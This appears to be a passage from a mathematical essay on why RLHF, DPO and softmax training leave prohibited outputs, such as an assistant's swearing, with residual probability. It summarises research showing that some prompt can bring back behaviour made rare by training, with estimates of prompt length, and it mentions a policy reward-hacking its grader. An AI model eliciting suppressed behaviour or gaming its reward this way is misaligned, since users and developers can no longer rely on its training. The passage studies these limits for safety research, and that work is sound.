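This matters when some violations are worse than others. Suppose one prohibited reply in ten abuses the customer and the other nine contain only a mild swear word. With a penalty of 1, prohibited replies become about 22,000 times rarer, but one in ten of those that remain is still abusive. To reduce that share, a developer has to penalize abuse more heavily. An extra penalty of 0.5 on abusive replies would reduce it to about one in 1,300.

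### The penalty token by token

The optimal policy also has a form in terms of next-token probabilities. Let $s$ be the part of the reply written so far. Its soft value is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where the sum covers every complete reply that begins with $s$. The soft value of an empty reply is $\beta\log Z$, and that of a finished reply is its reward.

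Adding up $\pi^*$ over all replies that begin with $s$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}/Z$. Dividing the same expression for $s$ followed by a token $a$ by the one for $s$ alone gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal policy thus favours tokens that raise the soft value and avoids tokens that lower it.

In the parcel example, the soft value depends only on the risk of swearing. If $h(s)$ is the probability that the reference model, continuing from $s$, ends up with a prohibited reply, then

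$$V(s)=\beta\log\!\big(1-h(s)\,(1-e^{-P/\beta})\big).$$

Suppose that after the words "what the", the reference model swears immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise doesn't swear in the rest of the reply. With $P=1$, the optimal policy swears at this point with probability 0.0004. It also writes "what the" about a tenth as often as the reference model.

The soft value of "what the" is about $-0.23$, much higher than the reference model's average future reward of $-0.9$, because the optimal policy can still choose a harmless next word. Zhang points out that adjusting each token by the average future reward generally targets a different policy from $\pi^*$, while using optimal soft values recovers $\pi^*$. In this example, using the averages would make "what the" about 8,100 times rarer relative to a riskless phrase, instead of ten times rarer.

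Once the reply contains a swear word, a violation is certain, so $h(s)=1$ and the soft value is $-P$ both before and after any further token. The exponent in the token formula is therefore zero, and the next-token probabilities are exactly those of the reference model. The penalty makes the optimal policy less likely to start a violation but doesn't shorten one that has started. If rewards also vary among prohibited replies, the policy continues as it would have after training without the penalty.

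*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training and found most of the KL divergence between them in the first few tokens of the output, where a model begins to refuse or comply. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training signal at a token depends on how that token changes the expected harm, so tokens after the harm is determined receive no signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a related result for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, in which early tokens dominate the gradient at the start of training.

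The two theoretical results describe how the model changes during training, whereas the token formula describes the ideal endpoint of training. The results and the formula are separate reasons to expect little change late in a reply. A developer can change the endpoint by penalizing each swear word instead of each reply that contains one. Each additional swear word then lowers the soft value again.

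### Prompts that raise the initial probability

The factor $e^{-P/\beta}$ is the same for every prompt, but $p_0$ varies. If a customer pastes in an angry, profane message and asks the assistant to repeat it word for word, a reference model that copies text reliably is almost certain to swear, so $p_0$ is close to 1. With $P=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the residual probability depends strongly on $p_0$.

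| Probability under the reference model | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000046 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 |
| 0.99 | 0.0045 |
| 0.9999 | 0.31 |
| 0.999999 | 0.98 |

The same penalty that almost eliminates swearing in reply to the parcel message leaves the probability of swearing at 98 percent in the last row. Reducing that probability to one in a billion would require a penalty of about 3.5. The calculation also assumes that training reached the optimum for the prompt. The objective does not constrain the policy on a prompt unlike any in training, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network generalizes.

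Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can always bring back a behaviour that training has made rare without removing it. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+,$$

in which $\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly, $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well and $\alpha$ is the initial weight of the bad component. A scoring function rates every sentence from $-1$ for very bad behaviour to $+1$ for very good.

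The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is positive and that the average score of $\mathbb{P}_-$ never rises above some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The components must also remain distinguishable. After any amount of text written by $\mathbb{P}_-$, their predictions for the next sentence must differ, on average, by a KL divergence of more than a fixed amount $d$. Then, for any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

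$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log 4\right).$$

The logarithm of $1/\alpha$ comes from Bayes' rule. Each sentence that is more typical of the bad component multiplies that component's odds by roughly $e^d$, so the number of sentences needed to restore its weight after training has shrunk it grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\alpha)$. From experiments with LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula then gives a length of about one to seven sentences. If a penalty of 1 with $\beta=0.1$ multiplied the odds of the bad component by $e^{-10}$, it would add between half a sentence and two sentences to that length.

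Wolf and colleagues note that any model's distribution can be split into components, for instance by the source of the training text, but the theorem's mixture assumption also requires a component that behaves badly after every prompt and always remains distinguishable from the rest. For example, a model that swore at random in one sentence per million, regardless of context, would have no such component with a fixed positive weight. Its probability of swearing would never be zero, but no prompt could make it swear more often.

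The odds formula leads to the same objection. If no prompt raises the reference model's probability of a violation above 0.9, then with $P=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy's probability of a violation is at most about 0.0004 on any prompt. How easily a prompt can bring back a penalized output therefore depends on how close to 1 it can raise the reference model's probability of that output, not only on whether the residual probability is above zero.

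Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the next sentence and that their framework assumes every sentence has a true behaviour score. Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so their experiments used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. A version of Llama 2 trained with RLHF lost its good behaviour at about the predicted rate, which supports the theory for the behaviours they tested. They leave open whether real models decompose as the theorem requires.

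They also estimated that $d$ was about five times as large in the RLHF model as in a pretrained one. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour both rarer and easier to single out. A larger $d$ shortens the prompt in the theorem, so this would offset part of the benefit of a smaller $\alpha$.

### Limits on the average rate of violations

A developer can also choose the acceptable rate of violations and let the training procedure find the penalty. The problem is then to maximize the KL-regularized objective subject to $\pi(A)\le\tau$, where $\tau$ is a limit above zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* solves a problem of this type, in which one reward must reach a minimum average while the policy maximizes another. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ attaches a price to the constraint, and the optimal policy has the familiar exponential form. For a limit on violations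 it is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[y\in A]}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y\in A]$ equals 1 for prohibited replies and 0 for all others, and $r$ is the reward without a penalty.

The multiplier takes the place of $P$. For the parcel message and a limit of one in a million, it is 0.92, the same penalty that the inverted odds formula gave. Under the optimal policy, the probability of swearing is exactly one in a million, because lowering it further would increase the KL term, and the constraint doesn't require that.

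The multiplier is finite if Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy swears with probability strictly below the limit $\tau$. The policy that never swears meets this condition for any $\tau$ above zero. Its objective, excluding the penalty, is only 0.001005 below the reference model's, and its probability of swearing is $\tau$ below the limit, so the multiplier cannot exceed $0.001005/\tau$. For a limit of one in a million, this bound is about 1,005, which is far above the true value of 0.92 but enough to show that the multiplier is finite.

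*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* stresses that such a guarantee applies to an average over prompts, not to each prompt or reply. Suppose one message in a thousand asks the assistant to repeat a customer's angry words, with $p_0=0.999999$, and all the others are the parcel message. A penalty of 1 gives an overall swearing rate of about 0.00098, which satisfies a limit of one in a thousand even though the assistant swears in 98 percent of its replies to the angry customers.

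Tightening the limit raises the multiplier slowly. In the parcel example, the multiplier rises by about 0.23 each time the limit is made ten times smaller. Every positive limit gives a finite multiplier. At a limit of exactly zero, no policy can do strictly better than the constraint requires, and no finite multiplier is large enough to enforce it.

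## Objectives whose optimum does contain exact zeros

A developer who wants an optimal policy that never swears has to change the objective. An infinite penalty on swearing makes its optimal probability exactly zero, and dropping the KL term or replacing it with a different divergence can do the same. Direct preference optimization can also push the probability of rejected replies towards zero, whether or not the developer intends it.

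### An infinite penalty

As the penalty $P$ grows, the factor $e^{-P/\beta}$ approaches zero, and the optimal policy for the parcel message approaches

$$\pi_\infty(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,b(y)}{1-p_0},\qquad b(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y\notin A,\\ 0 & \text{if } y\in A.\end{cases}$$

This is the reference model's distribution, conditional on the reply being permitted. It is also the target that Korbak and colleagues give for their dialogue system that must never generate a curse word, although their paper swaps the two values of $b$. Each permitted reply becomes about 1.01 times as likely as before. The limit does not depend on $\beta$, so it is the same at 0.01 as at 10. If rewards vary among the permitted replies, $\beta$ still determines how the policy divides its probability among them.

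The infinite-penalty limit is a poor objective for training a network. A policy that swears once in a trillion replies scores minus infinity, the same as one that swears in half its replies. A network with a softmax output always gives swearing some probability, so every policy it can represent gets this score and training cannot improve it. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\infty)$, which measures the shortfall from the optimum, is also infinite for all of these policies.

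Swapping the two distributions solves this problem. For a policy that swears with probability $q$ and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\infty\,\|\,\pi)=-\log(1-q)$. This is 0.01005 nats for the reference model and a millionth of a nat for a policy that swears once in a million replies, so training can make progress. Korbak and colleagues describe generative distributional control, a method that minimizes the divergence in this direction, and say its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized fine-tuning. A network trained this way can approach the non-swearing target without reaching it.

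A filter can sample from $\pi_\infty$ exactly. It draws a reply from the reference model and, if the reply contains a swear word, discards it and draws another. On average this takes $1/(1-p_0)$ drafts, which is 1.01 for the parcel message and a million for the customer who wants an angry message repeated word for word, where $p_0=0.999999$. The sampling is exact only if the filter recognizes every prohibited reply. If it misses half of them by probability, swearing falls from 1 percent to only 0.503 percent. The result is slightly above 0.5 percent because discarding some replies raises the probability of all the others, including the prohibited ones the filter missed.

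### A limit of exactly zero

Slater's condition fails for the constraint $\pi(A)\le 0$, because no policy can give swearing a probability below zero. That alone does not prove the multiplier $\lambda$ is infinite, since some problems that fail the condition still have a finite multiplier.

The dual function settles the matter. For each $\lambda$ it gives the best score available when every prohibited reply costs $\lambda$. In the parcel example it is

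$$g(\lambda)=\beta\log\big(1-p_0+p_0\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}\big).$$

The correct multiplier would minimize $g$, but no finite multiplier does, because $g$ keeps falling as $\lambda$ grows. It approaches $\beta\log(1-p_0)=-0.001005$ without reaching it. This limit is exactly the score of the policy that never swears, so the dual problem still gives the right score.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* includes an algorithm that finds multipliers step by step, raising a multiplier in proportion to the violation whenever the policy breaks the constraint. Its convergence guarantee assumes that the correct multiplier lies in a finite range, but no finite multiplier is correct when the constraint's limit is zero. If a developer ran the algorithm on the parcel example anyway, with the step size that the paper's smoothness bound allows, the probability of swearing after $t$ steps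 would be about $1/(100+4t)$. It would be $2.5\times10^{-7}$ after a million steps, and each further tenfold reduction would take ten times as many steps, because the adjustments shrink as the violations become rarer.

A zero limit on the average probability of swearing constrains every training prompt, because an average of probabilities can be zero only if each one is zero. A small positive limit has the disadvantage that the assistant could meet it while nearly always swearing on a few prompts.

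### No KL term

With $\beta=0$, the objective is the average reward alone, and a finite penalty can produce exact zeros. In the parcel example, the optimal policies under any positive penalty, even $P=0.001$, are exactly those that never swear. The permitted replies all earn the same reward, so an optimal policy can divide its probability among them in any way.

If rewards also differ among permitted replies, all but the highest-scoring ones get zero probability. A polite reply that scores 0.01 below the best one gets zero probability, just as a swear word does. With $\beta=0.1$, the same difference would lower its odds relative to the best reply by less than 10 percent.

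The optimum can also assign zero probability to the wrong replies. In the earlier variation, funny swearing replies earned 1.5 before a penalty of 1, and the optimal policy with $\beta=0.1$ gave them 13 percent of its probability. Without the KL term, the optimal policy gives them all of its probability and gives every permitted reply zero.

Korbak and colleagues list signs of this collapse in published work on translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code, where text became less fluent and less varied. They also argue that variety matters even when a task has a single best answer, because a full distribution can represent the model's uncertainty, and comparing many samples can often find a better answer than taking the most probable output.

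One objection is that users often want a policy with no randomness. Someone who asks one question is better served by getting the best answer every time than by sometimes getting the second-best. If an application needs ten different attempts at a problem, the developer can reward each attempt for succeeding where the others fail. This rewards variety more directly than requiring the policy to stay close to a model of web text.

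The objection is strong when the reward is reliable. If the reward is unreliable, the highest-scoring output may be one whose score is wrong, and a policy that puts all its probability on that output cannot produce a better one. Ackermann and colleagues' unregularized policy, for example, learned to get high scores from its grader while its accuracy fell to 1.9 percent.

Rewards from programs that check an answer are harder to exploit than learned rewards, and some developers of reasoning models, such as the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams that Ackermann and colleagues cite, have dropped the KL term when using these programs. The optimum in such runs gives wrong answers zero probability, but the trained models may not. Algorithms such as PPO still restrict how far each update moves the policy, and no finite number of exact KL-regularized steps would produce a zero. However, without a fixed reference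 model in the objective, the formula for $\pi^*$ no longer predicts how much probability remains.

### Other divergences

KL belongs to a family called $f$-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence used so far. For a smooth $f$, every output with positive probability at the optimum satisfies

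$$f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)=\frac{r(y)-c}{\beta},$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one.

If $f'(t)$ falls without limit as $t$ approaches zero, some positive ratio satisfies the equation however low an output's reward is, so every output has positive probability. If $f'(t)$ instead approaches a finite value $\ell$, no positive ratio satisfies the equation for outputs whose right-hand side is below $\ell$, and the optimal policy gives those outputs a probability of exactly zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* proves this for strictly convex $f$.

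*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts common divergences by whether $f'$ is defined at zero, which is an equivalent test. Adding the limits of $f$ and $f'$ to the paper's list shows which property matters.

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | $f$ as $t\to0$ | $f'$ as $t\to0$ | Zeros at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, as in fine-tuning | $t\log t$ | 0 | $-\infty$ | No |
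| KL with the arguments swapped | $-\log t$ | $\infty$ | $-\infty$ | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | $t\log t-(t+1)\log\frac{t+1}{2}$ | 0.69 | $-\infty$ | No |
| Pearson's $\chi^2$ plus KL | $(t-1)^2+t\log t$ | 1 | $-\infty$ | No |
| Pearson's $\chi^2$ | $(t-1)^2$ | 1 | $-2$ | Possible |
| Total variation | $\frac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 0.5 | $-0.5$ | Possible |

Only the divergence in the second row becomes infinite when the policy gives an output zero probability. The other divergences that exclude zeros do so through their slope, as ordinary KL does. Wu and colleagues restrict their theory to divergences that exclude zeros because the optimal policy then has an explicit formula.

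Total variation gives the simplest case. If the policy moves probability from swearing to permitted replies, the divergence is $p_0-q$, and the objective is $-Pq-\beta(p_0-q)$. This is linear in $q$, so a penalty below $\beta$ changes nothing, while a penalty above $\beta$ reduces the probability of swearing to exactly zero.

Pearson's $\chi^2$ lies between the two extremes. Its optimum is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[1+\frac{r(y)-c}{2\beta}\right]_+,$$

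where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the parcel message this simplifies to

$$q=p_0\left[1-\frac{P\,(1-p_0)}{2\beta}\right]_+.$$

The probability of swearing falls in a straight line as the penalty rises and reaches zero at $P=2\beta/(1-p_0)$, which is 0.202 when $\beta=0.1$.

| Penalty $P$ | Probability of swearing with KL | Probability of swearing with $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|
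| 0.05 | 0.61% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.51% |
| 0.15 | 0.22% | 0.26% |
| 0.202 | 0.13% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.000046% | 0 |

With small penalties, $\chi^2$ leaves more swearing than KL does, because near the reference model this version of $\chi^2$ is about twice as large as the KL divergence. Some papers multiply $\chi^2$ by ½. The two curves then start with the same slope, and $\chi^2$ removes all swearing at a penalty of 0.101, where KL still leaves 0.37 percent.

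KL is the boundary between divergences that allow zeros and those that do not. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* gives the optimum for power divergences, a family indexed by $\alpha$ that includes half of Pearson's $\chi^2$ at $\alpha=2$ and approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The optimum can contain exact zeros for any $\alpha$ above 1, but never for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Even at $\alpha=1.1$, which is close to KL, a penalty just above 1 with $\beta=0.1$ reduces the probability of swearing to exactly zero, while KL leaves it at $4.6\times10^{-7}$.

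### The cost of zeros under χ²

The penalty that removes swearing under $\chi^2$ depends heavily on the prompt. With $\beta=0.1$, the two divergences compare as follows.

| Probability of swearing under the reference model | With KL, $P=1$ | With $\chi^2$, $P=1$ | Penalty for complete removal with $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00000046 | 0 | 0.202 |
| 0.5 | 0.000045 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.0045 | 0.94 | 20 |
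| 0.999999 | 0.98 | 0.999994 | 200,000 |

Under $\chi^2$, a penalty of 1 removes swearing whenever the reference model swears with probability at most 0.8, but it barely reduces swearing on prompts that almost force a swear word. To stop swearing there, the policy has to make rare permitted replies far more common, and such increases make the $\chi^2$ term very large. Under KL, a penalty of about 3.5 was enough to reduce swearing on the hardest of these prompts to one in a billion. At this coefficient, $\chi^2$ would be a worse choice than KL for a developer worried about adversarial prompts, even though it gives exact zeros on other prompts.

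The $\chi^2$ optimum also gives zero probability to any reply whose reward is at least $2\beta$ below $c$, whether or not the developer meant to penalize it. If rewards had a variance of 1, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, and were normally distributed under the reference model, the optimum with $\beta=0.1$ would exclude replies that make up about 69 percent of the reference model's probability.

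Researchers use $\chi^2$ in fine-tuning for a different reason, to limit how much more likely an output can become. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL optimum can multiply an output's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, which is 22,000 when $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Adding a $\chi^2$ term lowers this bound to $1+R/\beta$, or 11, up to a constant factor.

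$\chi^2$-preference optimization keeps a KL term alongside $\chi^2$ because exact zeros would break the method. Like direct preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers and works out rewards from the policy's probabilities, so different rewards for an output must give it different probabilities. Under pure $\chi^2$, an output with probability zero could have any reward below the cutoff, and the policy can't be used to determine which.

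Huang and colleagues use the function $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2+t\log t$, whose slope is $f'(t)=t+\log t$. The logarithm falls without limit as $t$ approaches zero, so every output keeps positive probability. For the parcel message with $P=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the probability of swearing is about $1.3\times10^{-6}$, nearly three times what KL alone leaves. The extra $\chi^2$ term penalizes moving away from the reference model more heavily, but it does not remove swearing in this example.

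The weight of the KL term hardly matters for their theory, because they prove the same performance guarantee when they multiply the term by any positive $\gamma$ up to 1. With $\gamma=0.1$, the probability of swearing in the parcel example is about $10^{-41}$. Even a small KL term rules out exact zeros, but no one could distinguish this probability from zero by sampling.

### One-sided preferences in direct preference optimization

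Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the KL-regularized optimum and can still drive an output's probability towards zero. Raters compare two replies to a prompt and choose $y_w$ over $y_l$. The loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$. By the formula for $\pi^*$, $m$ is the difference in reward that the policy implies between the two replies. The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$.

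Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair of replies in which everyone prefers the same one. A preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the rejected reply zero probability. Increasing $\beta$ does not help, because an infinite difference divided by $\beta$ is still infinite. The original argument does not apply here because it assumes a finite penalty, and unanimous data imply an infinite one even though the developer never chose it.

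Small data sets produce unanimity by chance. If 80 percent of people would prefer one reply, three independent raters will all choose it about half the time. If each pair has only one label, every pair is unanimous.

The difference is finite again if the labels disagree even a little. If a fraction $\hat p$ of them mark $y_w$ as preferred, the loss is smallest at $m=\log\big(\hat p/(1-\hat p)\big)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\hat p=0.8$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the rejected reply against the preferred one by $4^{-10}$, or about one in a million. With $\hat p=0.99$, the factor is about $10^{-20}$.

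This analysis assumes that the probabilities of each pair can vary separately. A real network uses the same weights for all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar replies can limit how far the probabilities move, and training stops after finitely many steps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues still expect overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models, whose possible prompts and replies vastly outnumber the labels.

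"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" explains why ordinary RLHF is less affected. The RLHF reward network is trained on the same one-sided labels, and fitting them perfectly would require infinite reward differences. But developers regularize the network and it underfits, so the differences stay finite and the KL term still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward network, so it lacks this protection.

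Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the probability that a reply wins a comparison as its reward. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so the KL term still matters when raters are unanimous. If there are only two possible replies and one always wins, their rewards differ by 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of the losing reply by $e^{-5}$, or about 1/148.

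### Where the freed probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies change relative to each other. Suppose both start with probability 0.3, and all other replies share the remaining 0.4. One policy raises the preferred reply to 0.6 and lowers the rejected one to 0.006. Another lowers the preferred reply to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.001. The loss is the same for both, since each makes the preferred reply a hundred times as likely as the rejected one. But under the second policy, the total probability of all other replies rises from 0.4 to 0.899.

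Training does produce policies of the second kind. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes likelihood displacement, in which preferred replies become less likely while the loss steadily improves. Some of the probability can go to replies that mean the opposite of the preferred one, and this happened even in experiments with one prompt and one-token replies. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that the likelihood of both chosen and rejected replies falls sharply after DPO. It names similarity between the two replies as an important cause, and in one of its example pairs both replies are "Female."

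*The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, argues that a fall in both probabilities can be desirable when the network generalizes well, because the probability can move to better replies that the data set does not contain. Without such generalization, DPO can make worse replies more likely.

They also prove that DPO can give probability to replies outside the reference model's support, which the KL-regularized objective forbids. In their construction, the reference model can produce only two of three replies. The trained policy's implied rewards for those two are slightly too low, so their probabilities add up to less than one, and the third reply receives the rest. With $\beta=0.1$ and implied rewards only 0.01 too low, the third reply gets a probability of 9.5 percent. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, but the loss does not penalize this because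 the third reply never appears in the data.

A reference model with a softmax output gives every reply a nonzero probability, so the literal version of this failure cannot occur, but an extremely improbable reply can still become common in the same way. For the parcel assistant, DPO may nearly eliminate the particular swearing replies that raters rejected while making other swearing replies more likely. One-sided comparisons apply an unbounded penalty only to the replies in the data, whereas an infinite penalty on $A$ covers every prohibited reply.

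## Softmax outputs and the gradients that push them down

Changing the objective can make zero the best probability for a swear word, but a standard language model cannot assign it zero because its final step, the softmax function, turns finite scores into strictly positive probabilities. Gradient training changes those scores by finite amounts, and the gradient that lowers an unwanted output's score usually shrinks as the output becomes rarer.

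### The softmax floor

Each time the program needs a new token, the network computes a real number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. If $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, its probability is

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is positive, so every token has positive probability. To see how small that probability can be, let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary and $R$ the gap between the largest and smallest logits. The numerator is at least $e^{z_{\min}}$ and the denominator is at most $Ve^{z_{\max}}$, which gives

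$$\pi(a)\ge\frac{e^{-R}}{V}.$$

With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a range of 30, for example, no token can have a probability below $1.9\times10^{-18}$.

A text of $T$ tokens has probability at least $(e^{-R}/V)^T$, where $R$ is now the largest range at any position in the text. For 24 tokens and the same range, the bound is about $3\times10^{-426}$. The lower bound for the whole prohibited set is much higher. If some swear word is a single token, a reply can begin with it, so the probability of swearing is at least $1.9\times10^{-18}$. A model with finite weights and a limit on input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so a single value of $R$ covers all of them.

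A softmax over finite logits gives every token positive probability, so the reference model gives prohibited outputs positive probability, as the KL argument assumes. The trained policy also uses a softmax, so swearing remains possible even if the penalty is infinite, the objective is minimized only by exact zeros, or training stops far from the optimum. The KL argument is still needed to predict how much probability remains. A program can make a token's probability zero by setting its logit to minus infinity, but that zero comes from the program's rule, not from training.

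Some theory relies on policies giving every action positive probability. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) restricts its analysis to such policies. Because a softmax policy always has this property, the algorithm needs no extra step to maintain it.

As with the policy that never swears, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{target})$ is infinite for every softmax policy if the target gives any output zero probability. The floor keeps the divergence in the other direction finite. A text's log probability is at least $-T(R+\log V)$, so

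$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\pi)\le T\,(R+\log V).$$

For 24-token replies and a range of 30, the bound is about 980 nats. Fan shows that reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning minimizes the divergence in this second direction. The method samples replies from the reference model, weights each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and trains the network to make them more likely. An infinite penalty gives a swearing reply a weight of zero, so the method trains only on the permitted replies.

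### The push on a logit

Suppose a policy chooses among a fixed set of outputs, each with its own logit, and training maximizes the average reward without a KL term. Raising the logit of $a$ raises the probability of $a$ and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial\pi(b)}{\partial z_a}=\pi(b)\big(\mathbf{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)\big).$$

Multiplying by the rewards and adding over $b$ gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_a}\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\big(r(a)-\bar r\big),$$

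where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, build their analysis on this formula. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the corresponding update for the tokens of a language model.

The gradient pushes an output up if it is better than average and down if it is worse. The size of the push is proportional to the output's probability, so an output that is already rare receives almost no push, however bad it is.

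Mei and colleagues prove that, in a longer text, the push on a token is also proportional to how often the policy reaches the point where that token could come next. If the parcel assistant writes "what the" in one reply per thousand, the push on a swear word at that point is a thousandth of what it would be if every reply contained those words.

A penalized output can become more likely at first if its reward is above the policy's average. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three actions that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is about 0.15. The second action's reward is well above that, and the action is five times as likely as the best one, so the gradient initially raises its logit more than four times as fast. The policy moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. If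 the starting probabilities of the first two actions are swapped, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 steps.

### Why the decline is slow

The parcel example can be treated as a choice between two outputs, one that swears and one that doesn't. The swearing output has probability $q$ and a reward of $-P$, and the average reward is $-Pq$. The gradient therefore lowers the swearing logit at a rate of $Pq(1-q)$ and raises the other logit at the same rate. If $t$ is the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, then for small steps

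$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-2P\,q^2(1-q)^2.$$

When $q$ is small, the last factor is close to 1. The reciprocal $1/q$ then grows at a steady rate of $2P$, and

$$q(t)\approx\frac{1}{1/p_0+2Pt}.$$

Starting from $p_0=0.01$ with $P=1$, the decline takes the following times.

| Probability of swearing | Training time |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 450 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 4,950 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 500,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 50,000,000 |

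Each further hundredfold reduction in probability takes about a hundred times as long. Making the penalty ten times larger shortens these times only by a factor of ten, but it can lower the probability at the KL-regularized optimum by many orders of magnitude.

The process is even slower when the probability is divided among more outputs. If there were two thousand equally likely replies, each with its own logit, and half contained swearing, the gradient on each logit would be about a thousandth as large and the probability of swearing would take a thousand times as long to fall. A real network avoids much of this delay because replies share weights, so learning to avoid one reply that contains swearing also affects similar ones.

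Supervised training on permitted replies alone has the same problem. With two outputs, its loss is $-\log(1-q)$, and the gradient on the swearing logit is again proportional to $q$ when $q$ is small. The probability of swearing then follows approximately the same curve as with $P=1$, and each clean example reduces it by less than the one before.

Mei and colleagues prove that the $1/t$ rate holds generally for this kind of training. With exact gradients, the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one is at most a constant divided by the number of steps, $t$. They also show that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of at most 1, the gap after enough steps is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. In the parcel example with $P=1$ and a learning rate of 1, this lower bound is $1/(6t)$, a third of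 the value calculated above for large $t$.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that training on sampled rewards converges to the best policy with any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to logits that share parameters, under certain conditions on the shared features, and finds that the average shortfall shrinks roughly as $(\log t)/t$. In both cases, the probabilities of inferior actions approach zero in the limit but remain positive at every finite step.

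### The KL term and the speed of training

A KL term changes the optimal $q$ but doesn't remove the factor $q$ from the gradient. For the parcel message with $P=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal $q$ is $4.6\times10^{-7}$. Ordinary gradient training that starts from $q=0.01$ takes a training time of about 4.1 million to get within a factor of two of that value. A run that stops earlier leaves the probability of swearing further above the optimum.

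Mei and colleagues also prove that with an entropy bonus, which has the same effect as a KL term with a uniform reference model, the gap to the optimum shrinks exponentially. This doesn't guarantee fast training, because their bound on the rate is proportional to the smallest probability that any action has. The parcel example has the same limitation. Near the optimum, its rate is only $2\beta q$, so halving the remaining error in the logits takes a training time of about 7.6 million.

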